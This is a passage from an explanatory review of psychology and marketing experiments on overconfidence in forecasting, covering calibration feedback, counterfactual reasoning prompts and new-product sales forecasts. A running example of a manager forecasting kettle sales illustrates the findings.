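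A written record of each forecast can protect against overconfidence only if someone looks at it. Yang and colleagues designed an "error reminder" that shows entrepreneurs their past forecast errors, as part of two field experiments that followed nearly 1,000 firms. A company can do something similar by showing a manager her earlier ranges next to actual sales when she makes a new forecast. With enough forecasts, these comparisons give her calibration feedback.

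### Experiments with calibration feedback

Calibration feedback avoids some of these problems because it summarizes many judgments and uses what people said at the time. In the first experiment of *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received comprehensive feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The two experiments trained only 24 people, and about a third of them already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

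Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) argue that learning this fast suggests people simply adjusted the numbers they reported. For example, someone who learns that her 90% judgments are right 75% of the time can say "75%" whenever she feels 90% sure. Such a rule should help if small samples cause overconfidence. But Koriat and colleagues also point out that the training did not carry over to some other tasks, so people may go wrong earlier, when they weigh the evidence.

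Even if one round of feedback is enough, managers may need a lot of practice, because one round in these experiments involved 200 judgments. A company with three launches a year would need about 67 years to collect that many from its own launches, so its managers would have to practise on other questions.

Outcome feedback is easier to give than calibration feedback, and the experiments that Kelly and Mandel review do not clearly show that it is worse. Several found that outcome feedback improved calibration, and one from 2012 found that adding calibration feedback made no difference. But in a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, outcome feedback turned overconfidence into underconfidence. This can happen if people take a few surprising answers as a sign that they know less than they do. More evidence supports calibration feedback, including Benson and Önkal's forecasting experiment,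 but Kelly and Mandel also list exceptions.

Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, directly compared the two kinds of feedback in two controlled experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two urban areas had the larger population and said how confident they were. One group got no feedback. A second group was told after each answer whether the answer was right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. A third group got the same feedback plus a score for each answer, and was told after each block how overconfident or underconfident they had been.

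The score came from a modified logarithmic rule. The basic rule scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, which rewards them for saying what they believe. If a manager believes a launch has a 70% chance of success, her expected score is −0.61 if she says 70% and −0.76 if she says 90%. Martin and Mandel hoped their version would be easier to learn from, but neither kind of feedback improved calibration in either experiment.

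*Influencing Confidence* reports the opposite result from a similar task. In its first study, people judged which product cost more in each of 50 pairs of IKEA products. One group then received a diagram of their own calibration, a written summary and advice, and was less confident on 50 further judgments. Simply telling people that they had done very badly, whether or not it was true, also reduced their confidence, but by much less.

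The advice may explain why the feedback worked here. Martin and Mandel's participants learned that they were, say, 10 points overconfident, but had to work out for themselves what to do about it. Or they may not have been very overconfident to start with. Kelly and Mandel's analysts also compared the populations of pairs of cities, and before any training they were underconfident on average. If Martin and Mandel's participants were similar, there was little overconfidence for feedback to remove. Either way, these large experiments make it unlikely that a company can fix overconfidence just by sending its managers an automatic score.

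### Better judgment or lower confidence

Feedback can improve a forecaster's calibration by helping her tell which of her forecasts deserve confidence, or just by making her less sure of all of them.

A common measure of probability forecasts, the Brier score, rewards both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a manager makes ten predictions, is 90% sure of each and gets seven right. Her Brier score is

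(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25.

If feedback leads her to say 70% for all ten, her score improves to 0.21, although she is no better at telling the good predictions from the bad ones. Now suppose she learns to tell them apart. She is 90% sure of five predictions, all of which turn out right, and 50% sure of the other five, of which two turn out right. Her mean confidence is still 70%, but her score is 0.13. A company choosing which kettle to launch would benefit much more from this second kind of learning, because it would know which predictions to rely on.

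The later studies in *Influencing Confidence* suggest that people mostly adjust their confidence to match the feedback they get. The researchers gave some participants false calibration feedback. Participants became less confident when told they were overconfident and more confident when told they were underconfident, which also affected their calibration and Brier scores. Since the feedback was false, it can't have taught them anything about how well they judged prices. A company should therefore check its figures before telling managers they are overconfident, because the managers may well believe it.

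Kelly and Mandel's study of analysts supports the same conclusion. The analysts took a commercial online course of three to four hours, with six calibration tests, each followed by both kinds of feedback. The course also taught them to check their confidence by imagining a choice between two bets. They could win $1,000 if their answer was right, or spin a wheel that gave them a chance of winning $1,000 equal to their stated confidence. An analyst who says she is 90% sure but prefers the wheel is less sure than she says. The course also taught a form of counterfactual reasoning, in which analysts assumed their answer was wrong and explained why.

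Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% intervals for the populations of 20 cities and answered 20 true-or-false questions comparing pairs of cities. Their average overconfidence across both tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but after the course their overconfidence about the intervals was nearly cancelled out by their underconfidence about the true-or-false answers. The published averages imply that their intervals contained the true figure roughly 36% to 48% of the time before the course and 64% to 76% afterwards, a large gain but still well short of 90%. They became even more underconfident about the true-or-false questions. They got 80% of these right before the course and 76% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

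The analysts became less confident on both the true-or-false questions and the intervals, whereas a better sense of their own knowledge would have made them more confident on the true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less sure, and suggest this was partly because it covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence. The study had no control group, so practice may explain some of the change. The study also can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the other techniques.

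Making people less sure is still useful if they are overconfident. A manager whose 90% intervals contain actual sales half the time would benefit from a course like this even if she only learned to widen them. But Kelly and Mandel cite research on more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts, which were underconfident, so analysts who applied the lesson at work could have made their forecasts worse. A company would do better to test its managers first and train only the overconfident ones, on the kind of forecast where they showed overconfidence.

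Forecasters did seem to learn something more in an experiment much closer to sales forecasting. Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, asked people to forecast time series, sequences of past values such as monthly sales. Participants gave prediction intervals, received feedback and then did the same for new series, changing the stated probability if they wanted to. The series differed in noise, in the scale on which people saw them and in whether they had a trend. Participants were overconfident at first and improved significantly after feedback. Bolger and Önkal-Atay found that participants had not just switched to extremely wide intervals and very high probabilities. Most of the improvement seemed to come from learning to judge how noisy each series was.

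Suppose two kettles each sell an average of 1,000 units a month, but the standard deviation of monthly sales is 50 units for one and 300 for the other. A manager who gives a range of 800 to 1,200 for both will almost always be right about the steady kettle, but only about half the time about the unpredictable one. If she learns only to be less sure, she may widen both ranges to 500 to 1,500. She will then be right about 90% of the time about the unpredictable kettle, but her range for the steady one will be six times as wide as it needs to be to be right that often. A manager who can judge how much each kettle's sales vary would give a range of about 920 to 1,080 for the steady kettle and 500 to 1,500 for the other.

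This is the best evidence here that feedback can teach forecasters a real skill, and it concerns the kind of forecast companies make for established products. A new kettle has no past sales from which to estimate random variation, so its manager would have to decide which products are similar enough and use their early sales instead.

### Whether the improvement carries over to new products

Every launch is new in some respect, so feedback on past launches helps only if managers can apply it to a different product. Rose and Windschitl (2008), in *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions*, tested something similar at the University of Iowa. Pairs of people competed at trivia and estimated their chances of beating each other in each category. As in Moore and Healy's quizzes, they tended to overplace themselves in easy categories, such as pop culture,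 and underplace themselves in hard ones, such as baroque music. One person in each pair had to win each category, so the true average chance of winning was 50% whether the category was easy or hard.

Rose and Windschitl measured the bias by subtracting the average estimate for hard categories from the average for easy ones. An unbiased group would have a difference of zero. After each round, participants received outcome feedback, meaning their own scores and their opponent's.

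| Experiment | Participants | Categories | Gap in first round (points) | Gap in last round (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56, about half with full feedback | New ones in each of three rounds | 35.7 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 44 | Same ones in all three rounds | 25.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 25 | Same two in all six rounds | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 54 | Same two in all six rounds | 25.5 | 9.2 |

People learned almost nothing when the categories changed every round. The improvement in the second experiment was small and may not have come from the feedback, because the gap fell by about as much, from 26.3 to 21.0 points, for two categories on which participants never took a quiz. The bias fell by half or more when people were given the same two categories six times, though the fall in the third experiment, which had only 25 people, was not statistically significant.

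At the end of the fourth experiment, Rose and Windschitl asked the same people about ten new categories, and the gap increased to 36.8 points. Some categories produce a larger gap than others, so this figure shouldn't be compared with the 25.5 points at the start. Better comparisons are the 32.3 points in the first round of the first experiment and the 44.0 points in an earlier study, both from people who had received no feedback. By that rough standard, six rounds of experience did little or nothing to reduce the gap in new categories.

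Most of the improvement also came from people becoming less pessimistic. In the fourth experiment, the average estimate for the hard category rose from 34% to 46%, while the estimate for the easy one fell only from 59% to 55%. In the third experiment, the estimate for the easy category rose from 58% to 62%. People may have paid more attention to good news than to bad, or they may have had more room to improve in the hard category, where their first estimates were further from 50%. Reducing pessimism is less useful to a company worried about optimistic managers than reducing optimism would be.

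Rose and Windschitl think that participants mainly became more confident about what their opponent knew in those two categories, and so gave that knowledge more weight. They doubt that participants became more cautious in general, because that would have helped with the new categories too. They also describe a 1986 auction experiment by Kagel and Levin in which people learned to stop overbidding against two rivals, then overbid again when they faced five. A manager might similarly learn from several kettle launches how strong a rival is, then underestimate the competition when the company starts selling toasters.

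The training experiments had somewhat better results, perhaps because calibration feedback concerns the forecaster's confidence rather than one opponent or product. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest gains on several related tasks that people had not trained on, but none on two others. Kelly and Mandel's analysts trained on varied general-knowledge questions and then gave better intervals for city populations, so the improvement carried over to a new subject. It did not carry over to a different type of judgment, and the analysts who improved most on intervals were no more likely than others to improve on the true-or-false questions. Someone who has practised yes-or-no predictions about launches may therefore be no better at giving sales ranges.

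There is some reason to expect training to carry over. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, tested people on general knowledge and on their memory of an event they had witnessed. People who were more overconfident in one tended to be more overconfident in the other. But even if overconfidence is a general tendency, a correction learned in one area may not spread to others.

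People sometimes learn a general lesson but don't apply it to a particular case. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, a paper on how people judge their own learning, reviews experiments in which participants memorised several lists of items. Participants realised that forming mental images worked better than repetition, but only their overall predictions reflected this, not their predictions for individual items. Similarly, a marketing manager may agree that new products usually sell less than forecast and still make no allowance for this when forecasting sales of her own product.

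The most encouraging evidence on real forecasts comes from *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), which reports a tournament in which 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more demanding version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The training was generic, so the students had to apply it to a subject they had not practised. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They compared students who were alike in the characteristics they had measured, so unmeasured differences may have affected the result. The Brier scores could also have improved only because students became less sure. Football forecasters also find out within days whether they were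 right, and the students made as many forecasts in 11 weeks as a company forecasting three launches a year would make in 17 years.

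## Laboratory experiments on counterfactual reasoning

A manager can use counterfactual reasoning on her first forecast because it doesn't require a record of past ones. Mahajan tried it on marketing predictions in 1992, but most of what researchers know about how it works comes from quiz questions and imaginary products. How much it helps varies between experiments, and this seems to depend largely on what people had to write and when.

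### Writing down reasons against an answer

The case for counterfactual reasoning rests mainly on two experiments in *Reasons for Confidence*, by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980). They suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their answer and neglect evidence against it. If so, having to write down the evidence against their answer should make people less overconfident.

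In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated how likely each of their answers was to be right. For ten more questions, they first spent about three minutes filling in a table with reasons for and against each answer and rating the strength of every reason. They received no feedback, but their overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Koriat and colleagues point out that calibration feedback had a similar effect on Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, whose overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0 on questions of similar difficulty.

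Most of the 6.3-point reduction in overconfidence came from better answers. People got 62.9% right without the table and 66.9% with it, a gain of 4.0 points, while their mean confidence fell 2.3 points, from 72.0% to 69.7%. Only the drop in confidence was statistically significant, so the gain in accuracy may be partly due to luck. If that gain was real, it would be worth more to a company than the drop in confidence, because a manager who made the same gain would predict launches better as well as doubt herself more.

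In the second experiment, Koriat and colleagues asked people to write much less. People chose an answer, wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each, and then said how sure they were. The table also gives the squared calibration score, where zero means perfect calibration.

| What people wrote | People | Overconfidence without and with the prompt (points) | Calibration score without and with the prompt |
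| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full table of reasons, before choosing | 68 | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One reason for their answer | 66 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One reason against their answer | 55 | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One reason of each kind | 68 | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Koriat and colleagues concluded that reasons against an answer are what help. Of the three groups in the second experiment, only the one that wrote only a reason against each answer had a significantly better calibration score, but the score improved by the same 0.006 in the group that wrote one reason for and one against. Mean confidence fell by 0.9 points in both groups, and by 0.6 points in the group that wrote only a reason in favour. People chose their answers before writing anything, so a reason could have made them right more often only if they went back and changed an answer. A single objection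 hardly moved average confidence, and the full table is the stronger evidence for the technique.

People find it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 people who had to write a reason against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. Koriat and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, though the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included. People who wrote one reason for their answer and one against often used the second only to qualify the first. A manager might similarly write that her kettle boils faster than any rival, then add that some buyers may not care about speed, without imagining a future in which the kettle fails.

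Koriat and colleagues also tested whether the table worked because people filled it in before choosing. They had another 44 people write one reason for each possible answer before choosing. Calibration didn't improve, so writing reasons first is not enough by itself. People may have already picked an answer in their heads before writing.

The more strongly people rated their first reason for the answer they chose, the surer they were of it, with a correlation of 0.66. Their confidence was essentially uncorrelated with the strength of their reasons for the other answer (0.00) or against the chosen one (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues infer that having to write objections made people less sure in general, but that they still relied on the supporting evidence when deciding which answers to be surest of. A manager who lists objections to five kettles might likewise lose a little confidence in all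 five, but no more in the one with a serious flaw than in the others.

### Predictions about one's own future

In a 1985 paper, Hoch tested the same idea on outcomes that, unlike quiz answers, nobody could yet know. He asked business students to predict how their job searches would turn out, which students tend to be too hopeful about. Those who thought of reasons why an outcome might not happen made more accurate predictions, while thinking of reasons why it would happen made little difference. This fits Koriat and colleagues' explanation, because a hopeful student has probably already thought of the favourable reasons.

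A job seeker can also influence the result, unlike someone answering a quiz question. *Addressing unrealistic optimism with counterfactual reasoning in an employability module* (Hanson and Burke, 2021) extended Hoch's study to grades. Second-year business students wrote reasons why they would or wouldn't get particular grades, and a control group wrote none. Students who wrote reasons why they wouldn't get a good grade were less likely to be unrealistically optimistic and more likely to get a good grade. The sample was small and came from a single degree programme, so the result needs repeating.

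If that holds, the exercise closed the gap between forecasts and results by both lowering the forecasts and improving the results. The same could happen with a product. A manager who writes that her kettle may fail because the lid leaks can have the lid fixed before the launch. Her original forecast may then turn out right, although she was overconfident when she made it. The company benefits, but it can't tell from comparing her forecast with sales whether the exercise improved her forecasting or the kettle.

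### Correcting confidence or just lowering it

Other researchers have had trouble repeating Koriat and colleagues' result. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, cite two examples, one of which, Fischhoff and MacGregor's *Subjective confidence in forecasts* (1982), dealt with forecasts rather than general knowledge. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, in *Categorical Confidence*, raise a different doubt, that the few methods known to reduce overconfidence may have worked by hinting to people how to change their answers. Someone asked to explain why she might be wrong can easily guess that the experimenter thinks she is too sure.

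A prompt that corrects overconfidence lowers confidence only where it is too high, whereas one that merely hints that people should be less sure lowers everyone's confidence. Testing a prompt on underconfident people can therefore show which it does. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) compared two prompts on this point. The usual one asked for reasons why a rejected answer could be right. The other asked people what information they were missing. For example, someone judging whether a Subway meatball sandwich has more calories than a McDonald's Quarter Pounder might note that she doesn't know how many meatballs the Subway sandwich contains.

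In one study reported by INSEAD Knowledge, people who answered multiple-choice questions with no prompt were overconfident by 24 points. Overconfidence was 18 points, a quarter lower, among people who wrote two reasons why another answer could be right, and 16 points, a third lower, among people who wrote down two pieces of missing information. In Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, a single objection also reduced overconfidence by about a quarter, so the two studies support each other better in relative terms than in raw points.

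The prompts' effects differed more in the next study, which covered nine topics, including state populations and calorie counts. People were overconfident about some topics and underconfident about others. Giving reasons for a rejected answer lowered confidence about equally in both kinds of topics, as Fischhoff and colleagues' explanation would predict. Listing missing information lowered confidence only in topics where people had been overconfident.

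The difference probably arises because people can find an argument against almost any answer, but those who know a subject well have less missing information to list. In their first study, Walters and colleagues also found that people who paid more attention to missing evidence were better calibrated and no less accurate. That finding is weaker because the researchers did not assign people to think that way, and those who did may already have been better judges.

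The second prompt also has a practical advantage for a manager. She might write that she doesn't know how many shops will stock the kettle, or what the main rival will charge next year. She can ring the shops to find out how many will stock it, but she has no way to find out the rival's price, so she should allow for that uncertainty in her range.

Sieck and colleagues think that people pick the more familiar of two answers and then build an explanation of why it is true, paying little attention to the other. In their two experiments, they had some people judge the answers separately, giving each a probability from 0% to 100% as if it were the only answer they had seen. This reduced both confidence and overconfidence, although the researchers did not ask for objections or missing information.

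A manager could do the same by estimating the chance that the kettle will sell at least 10,000 units and, on a separate page, the chance that it will sell fewer. If she writes 80% and 50%, the two add up to 130%, which suggests that her first answer understated the chance of a shortfall. Scaling them to add up to 100% would reduce her 80% to about 62%. However, Sieck and colleagues tested this kind of separation only on general knowledge, and she might notice at once that the second question is the first one reversed.

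### Why a first story is hard to undo

Managers often start a forecast with a story of how a launch will go or a comparison to an earlier product, rather than a list of reasons. Bolton (2003), in *Stickier priors*, tested whether later reasoning can undo the effect of starting this way. Her experiments are closer to marketing than the others, although most participants were undergraduates in an introductory marketing class.

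In Study 1, 92 students played the part of an executive thinking about the future of Internet shopping. Some spent five minutes writing a best-case or worst-case scenario, then five minutes writing a counterscenario in which the opposite happened. Bolton defined a scenario as a story of how events unfold over time, with vivid details. The others listed reasons for success and then for failure, or the other way round.

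Although each student spent as long on success as on failure, the order still mattered. Students who wrote two scenarios leaned towards the outcome they had written about first, so the counterscenario did not undo the first scenario. Students who wrote two lists of reasons leaned towards the outcome they had written about last. Bolton then gave everyone a balanced set of reasons from another source. This did not reduce the effect of order, and on some measures the effect seemed to grow, though not by enough to rule out chance.

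The counterscenario may still have helped. Bolton had no group that wrote only one scenario, so we can't tell how much of the first scenario's effect the second one removed, only that some of the effect remained.

The order in which people list reasons can shift their predictions towards either the first list or the second. Bolton describes a 1984 study in which Hoch asked people for reasons for and against an outcome. People gave more reasons of whichever kind they listed first, and their predictions leaned the same way. With a short delay between the lists, they gave a more even mix of reasons, and their predictions leaned towards the second list. Predictions seem to follow whichever arguments come to mind most easily, and a break gives the first set time to fade from memory. A manager who has just listed a product's strengths would do better to take a break before listing its weaknesses.

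Comparisons with past products work more like stories than like lists. In Study 3, 125 students considered whether a snack company should add a fictitious ingredient, vitalia, to all its products. Some got a suggestion to think of Diet Coke, a success, while listing reasons to add it, or of New Coke, a failure, while listing reasons not to. They spent three minutes on each list, with a three-minute distraction in between. The order of the lists made no difference among students who had no comparison in mind. Students who started with one of the colas still leaned towards the side it supported after listing reasons for the other side and, on average, after considering the other cola too.

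In Study 3A, Bolton made the comparison irrelevant and gave people far more information. She analysed answers from 141 people, including 40 MBA and 27 executive MBA students, all of whom had experience of the marketing simulation she used. They received market research on a new brand of an invented product, "vaporware", including test-market data. The only difference was that the company called the project "Diet Coke" for some and "New Coke" for others. People were more likely to recommend a launch, and more confident in it, when the project was called Diet Coke.

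Bolton then asked them to write what they knew about both colas and to answer again. The name accounted for about 2% of the variation in confidence the first time and about 20% the second, though it should have mattered less if they had weighed the two colas evenly. Confidence fell in the New Coke group and hardly changed in the Diet Coke group. The instruction to consider both seems to have led people to return to the comparison they started with. The two groups' forecasts of the new brand's market share, however, differed slightly at first and no longer differed after the New Coke group lowered its forecasts more.

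Study 3A is also the only one of Bolton's experiments in which forecasts could be checked for accuracy, because the simulation supplied the brand's actual market share. Both groups forecast too high, so thinking about a failure moved the New Coke group's forecasts closer to the actual share. Bolton suggests further study of reminders of past failures, since people seldom think of failure without prompting. She also warns that confidence in the Diet Coke group may have been too high to rise further.

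### Having to justify a forecast

Bolton's Study 2 tested whether people think more carefully about forecasts they may have to defend. In it, 190 students played the part of a new-product manager considering an electronic book. Some wrote a scenario in which the product succeeded, and some learned that they might have to justify their views to "senior management" in an interview. All then listed reasons for and against success before making their forecasts.

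Among students who had written a scenario, those who expected an interview gave higher probabilities of success. Among the others, expecting an interview made no difference to those probabilities, and may have made market-share forecasts a little more cautious. Bolton suspects that expecting an interview made the scenario writers work harder to tell a good story. The evidence is weaker than for the effects of order, because the combined effect of scenario and interview narrowly missed the usual standard of significance for both main forecasts. Still, the situation is familiar, since a manager who has just written an exciting launch plan usually has to defend it to someone senior.

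Two smaller experiments in the same paper fit this explanation. In one, students who wrote more elaborate scenarios made more extreme predictions. In the other, students who imagined electric cars succeeding were more optimistic than students who explained why the cars would succeed. This difference remained after a week had passed and the students had done some balanced reasoning.

### Estimating the parts before the total

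Bolton's Study 4 tried a different correction. It gave 92 students a story about a fictitious maker of home safety equipment that was planning a device to warn parents when a child strays from home. In some versions, the company's earlier product, a radon test kit, had won 50% of its market, and in others only 2%. A radon kit's market share has little bearing on demand for child monitors. The students had to estimate eight percentages, including the share of homeowners with children of the right age and the share of shops that would carry the device. Half of the students first gave an overall forecast of sales and market share.

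The radon kit's success raised the final forecasts of students who had started with an overall figure, but had no significant effect on those who went straight to the eight percentages. A manager should therefore estimate the parts before settling on a total, because once she has a total in mind she can adjust the parts to fit it.

Even estimates of the parts of a forecast may be biased by how an earlier product sold. Across all the students, the percentages averaged 60.5 when the earlier product had sold well and 55.7 when it had sold badly, a difference that was close to significant. The first average is 8.6% higher than the second. Seven of the eight percentages are multiplied together to estimate the market, and the eighth is the chance that a competitor appears. If each of the seven were 8.6% too high, the estimated market would be 78% too high.

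### What Bolton's forecasts can and can't tell us

Bolton measured how high people's forecasts were, not whether their confidence matched their accuracy. Suppose two groups of managers forecast a kettle's sales and differ only in that one wrote the success story first. That group forecasts 12,000 units and the other forecasts 9,000. At least one group must be wrong on average, because the order of writing doesn't affect sales, but nobody can tell which until the kettle is on sale. If both groups add a margin of 500 units either side, both ranges may be much too narrow, and an exercise that brought the forecasts together at 10,500 wouldn't change that.

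Her results therefore concern overestimation, and only indirectly. Internet shopping, electronic books and electric cars have all found large markets since, so the students who considered success first were arguably more accurate. The experiments do show that even after forecasters have considered both success and failure, their forecasts can depend on the order in which they did so, which is irrelevant. On most measures this effect was small to medium by the usual standards of psychology. However, the students spent only minutes writing, while a manager may hold on to the same story for a year.

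### How many objections to ask for

Financial analysts tend to make optimistic earnings forecasts when managers present their plans as scenarios. *Using counter-explanation to limit analysts' forecast optimism* (Kadous, Krische and Sedor, 2006) reports two experiments in which some analysts had to explain why the plans could fail. Those who had to give only a few explanations, which was fairly easy, made less optimistic forecasts than analysts who gave none, but those who had to give many, which was hard, were no less optimistic than analysts who gave none.

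The difficulty of thinking of many objections probably misled participants. A manager who easily thinks of two ways her kettle could fail may feel that failure is quite likely. If she has to find ten and gets stuck at six, she may decide that there can't be much wrong with the kettle and be no more worried than when she started, even though she has listed three times as many objections.

This result is consistent with Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, in which people had to write every reason they could find, because they produced only about three per question, counting both sides. It is harder to reconcile with the advice to imagine 20 scenarios before forming an opinion. In the small-sample model, a forecaster adds each imagined outcome to her sample, so 20 are better than three. But a real forecaster who struggles to imagine the last ten might draw the wrong conclusion from the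 difficulty.

Differences in how the two studies tested objections to a scenario explain much of the difference between Kadous and colleagues' success with a few objections and Bolton's results. Kadous and colleagues compared analysts who wrote objections with analysts who didn't, so they could detect a partial reduction in optimism. Bolton tested whether the first scenario had any remaining effect, which it would have had even if objections had partly reduced it. The analysts were also criticising someone else's plans, which is probably easier than finding fault with one's own.

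### Wording, number and order

The best-supported method is to ask forecasters what they don't know. This reduced overconfidence slightly more than asking them why another answer could be right, and it did not worsen underconfidence, which matters in a company where some managers are already too cautious. Asking why another answer could be right makes more sense when company records show that a manager is overconfident.

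It is sensible to ask for two or three objections. Asking for only one had little effect on average confidence in Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, and asking for many failed with Kadous and colleagues' analysts. The objections should be separate points rather than a counterscenario, because Bolton's students could offset one list with another but could not do the same with stories.

The evidence on when to do the exercise is less consistent. Writing reasons before choosing did not help Koriat and colleagues' extra group of 44, but Bolton's students resisted an irrelevant comparison only if they hadn't yet made an overall forecast. The manager would be safest doing the exercise before she names a sales figure or writes a launch plan. She could start with two unknowns, estimating how many shops will stock her kettle and how many each shop might sell, before working out a total. No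 experiment has tested this sequence, which is inferred from separate results.

Koriat and colleagues, Walters and colleagues, and Bolton didn't ask for prediction intervals, so their experiments can't confirm the small-sample model's prediction that thinking of an overlooked outcome will widen a manager's range. People who became less sure of a quiz answer might still give a sales range that is much too narrow.

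Many managers will already have a story by the time anyone asks them for a forecast, and asking them for a second one is then unlikely to be enough. A company could instead give the plan to someone who had no part in writing it and ask for two or three reasons why it might fail, which is close to what the analysts in Kadous and colleagues' experiments did. This would help only if the manager took those reasons seriously. The experiments didn't test whether she would, because the analysts who wrote the objections also made the forecasts.

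## Experiments on new-product sales forecasts

Most of the experiments so far asked people about quiz answers, or about products somebody else had planned. In *Behavioral Reasons for New Product Failure*, Markovitch, Steckel and colleagues (2014) had business students design, price and launch their own products in a computer game, so students who forecast too high ended up with stock they couldn't sell.

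### A business game with 444 launches

In the game, 330 graduate students at three Indian business schools each ran a paint company for five hours and four rounds of decisions, competing with five other students' companies. They created a product by choosing grades of pigment, binder and additives and setting a price. They could consult ten free reports and calculators on matters such as what customers wanted and what rivals charged. Buyers could choose imports if no student's paint suited them. The students launched 444 new products, including new versions of old ones.

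Before play began, the students predicted which fifth of the field they would finish in. Markovitch and colleagues classed students as overconfident if they predicted a finish in the top fifth but their company's average market value put them in the bottom fifth. This measures overplacement. It doesn't show whether the students were overprecise, because none of them gave a range for sales.

The researchers calculated each sales forecast by multiplying the number of units a student made by the percentage the student expected to sell. The share of the forecast that went unsold averaged 32% for the overconfident students and 22% for the rest. These errors are larger when measured against actual sales. If a product sells 68 of every 100 units forecast, the forecast is 47% above sales.

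| Share of the forecast that went unsold | Launches by overconfident students | Launches by other students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to a third | 50 (62%) | 269 (74%) |
| Between one and two thirds | 11 (14%) | 32 (9%) |
| More than two thirds | 20 (25%) | 62 (17%) |

Most of the overconfident students' forecasts were reasonable, and about one in six of the other students' forecasts missed almost completely. Overconfidence explained only about 1% of the variation in the unsold share after allowing for marketing, competition, work experience, degree subject and general optimism.

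Overconfident students also charged more, an average of 21.73 in the game's currency, which was 11.43% above the others' average of 19.50. They charged more even for paints that cost the same to make, so better ingredients don't explain the difference. They consulted almost as many reports as the others, an average of 4.8 out of ten compared with 4.9, although Markovitch and colleagues had expected them to look at less information.

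Higher prices explain part of the over-forecasting. With other influences held constant, the unsold share was 9.0 percentage points higher for overconfident students. When the researchers also controlled for price and the number of reports, the difference fell to 4.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. About half of the difference therefore remained, and the data can't show whether that half is real or due to chance, so they don't establish the researchers' conclusion that price fully accounts for the link.

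A manager can make this mistake without misjudging her product. Suppose she forecasts sales of 10,000 kettles at $30 each, then raises the price to $33 because she is sure customers will pay it. If she leaves the forecast at 10,000, it will probably be too high, even if it was right for the original price. She should redo the forecast whenever the price changes.

### Whether overconfidence caused the over-forecasts

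The link between overconfidence and over-forecasting is statistically weak. Markovitch and colleagues analysed it in two ways and reported a p-value (the probability of finding a link at least that strong if there were none) for each. When they used the three categories in the table, the p-value was below .065, which misses the usual standard of .05. When they used the exact unsold share, it was just below .05. Both analyses treat the 444 launches as independent, but many students launched more than one product. Someone who overprices one paint is likely to overprice the next, so these p-values overstate the evidence.

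The measure also misses most forecasts that were too low, because a student can't sell more paint than the company has made. Markovitch and colleagues therefore ran another analysis that compared forecasts with total demand and counted errors in both directions. They found no significant link between these errors and overconfidence. The estimated link was positive but smaller than its standard error, so overconfident students' errors could have been considerably larger than other students' or no larger at all. Overconfident students may have forecast too high without being less accurate overall, but this analysis can't confirm that.

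A more serious problem is that students had to do badly in the game to count as overconfident. Unsold paint ties up money and lowers a company's value, so over-forecasting could itself have put a student in the bottom fifth. Suppose confidence makes no difference, and every student who finishes in the bottom fifth leaves 32% of the forecast unsold, whatever she predicted beforehand. The overconfident group, all of whom finished in the bottom fifth, would then average 32%, and the other group would average less because most of its members finished higher. Markovitch and colleagues found these results and interpret them as an effect of overconfidence.

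Prices have the same problem, since overpricing can also cause a poor result. A fairer test would compare everyone who predicted a place in the top fifth with everyone who didn't, regardless of how they finished. Another would examine only the students who finished at the bottom, to see whether those who had expected to do well had over-forecast more than the rest. Markovitch and colleagues report neither comparison, so their study shows that some students who expected to win and then lost had also over-forecast, but not which caused which.

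### Choosing one product from several

Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing the task instead of sorting people by their results. In *From Noise to Bias*, Feiler and Tong report five experiments on choosing a new product, forecasting its demand and deciding how much to make. The results fitted their model, in which overestimating a product's demand makes people more likely to choose it. People's forecasts were unbiased when they considered products in isolation, but too high for the products they chose to launch.

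Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018), in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, found the same pattern in four studies of students and managers. Participants estimated house sale prices, job candidates' scores or the amount of money in jars (Association for Psychological Science, *New Research From Psychological Science*). They were generally unbiased when they judged one option at a time, but when judging a set, they overestimated the option they thought most valuable.

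In one of the housing experiments, people looked at listing sheets for recent home sales, chose the house they thought had sold for the most, and then estimated its price. Their estimates were significantly too high compared with estimates for single houses assigned at random. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* reports that in a later experiment, people overestimated the price of the house they would go on to choose even before they chose it. Selection alone was enough to make their estimates too high, since they couldn't have been justifying a choice they hadn't yet made and had no obvious reason to want a stranger's house to have sold for more.

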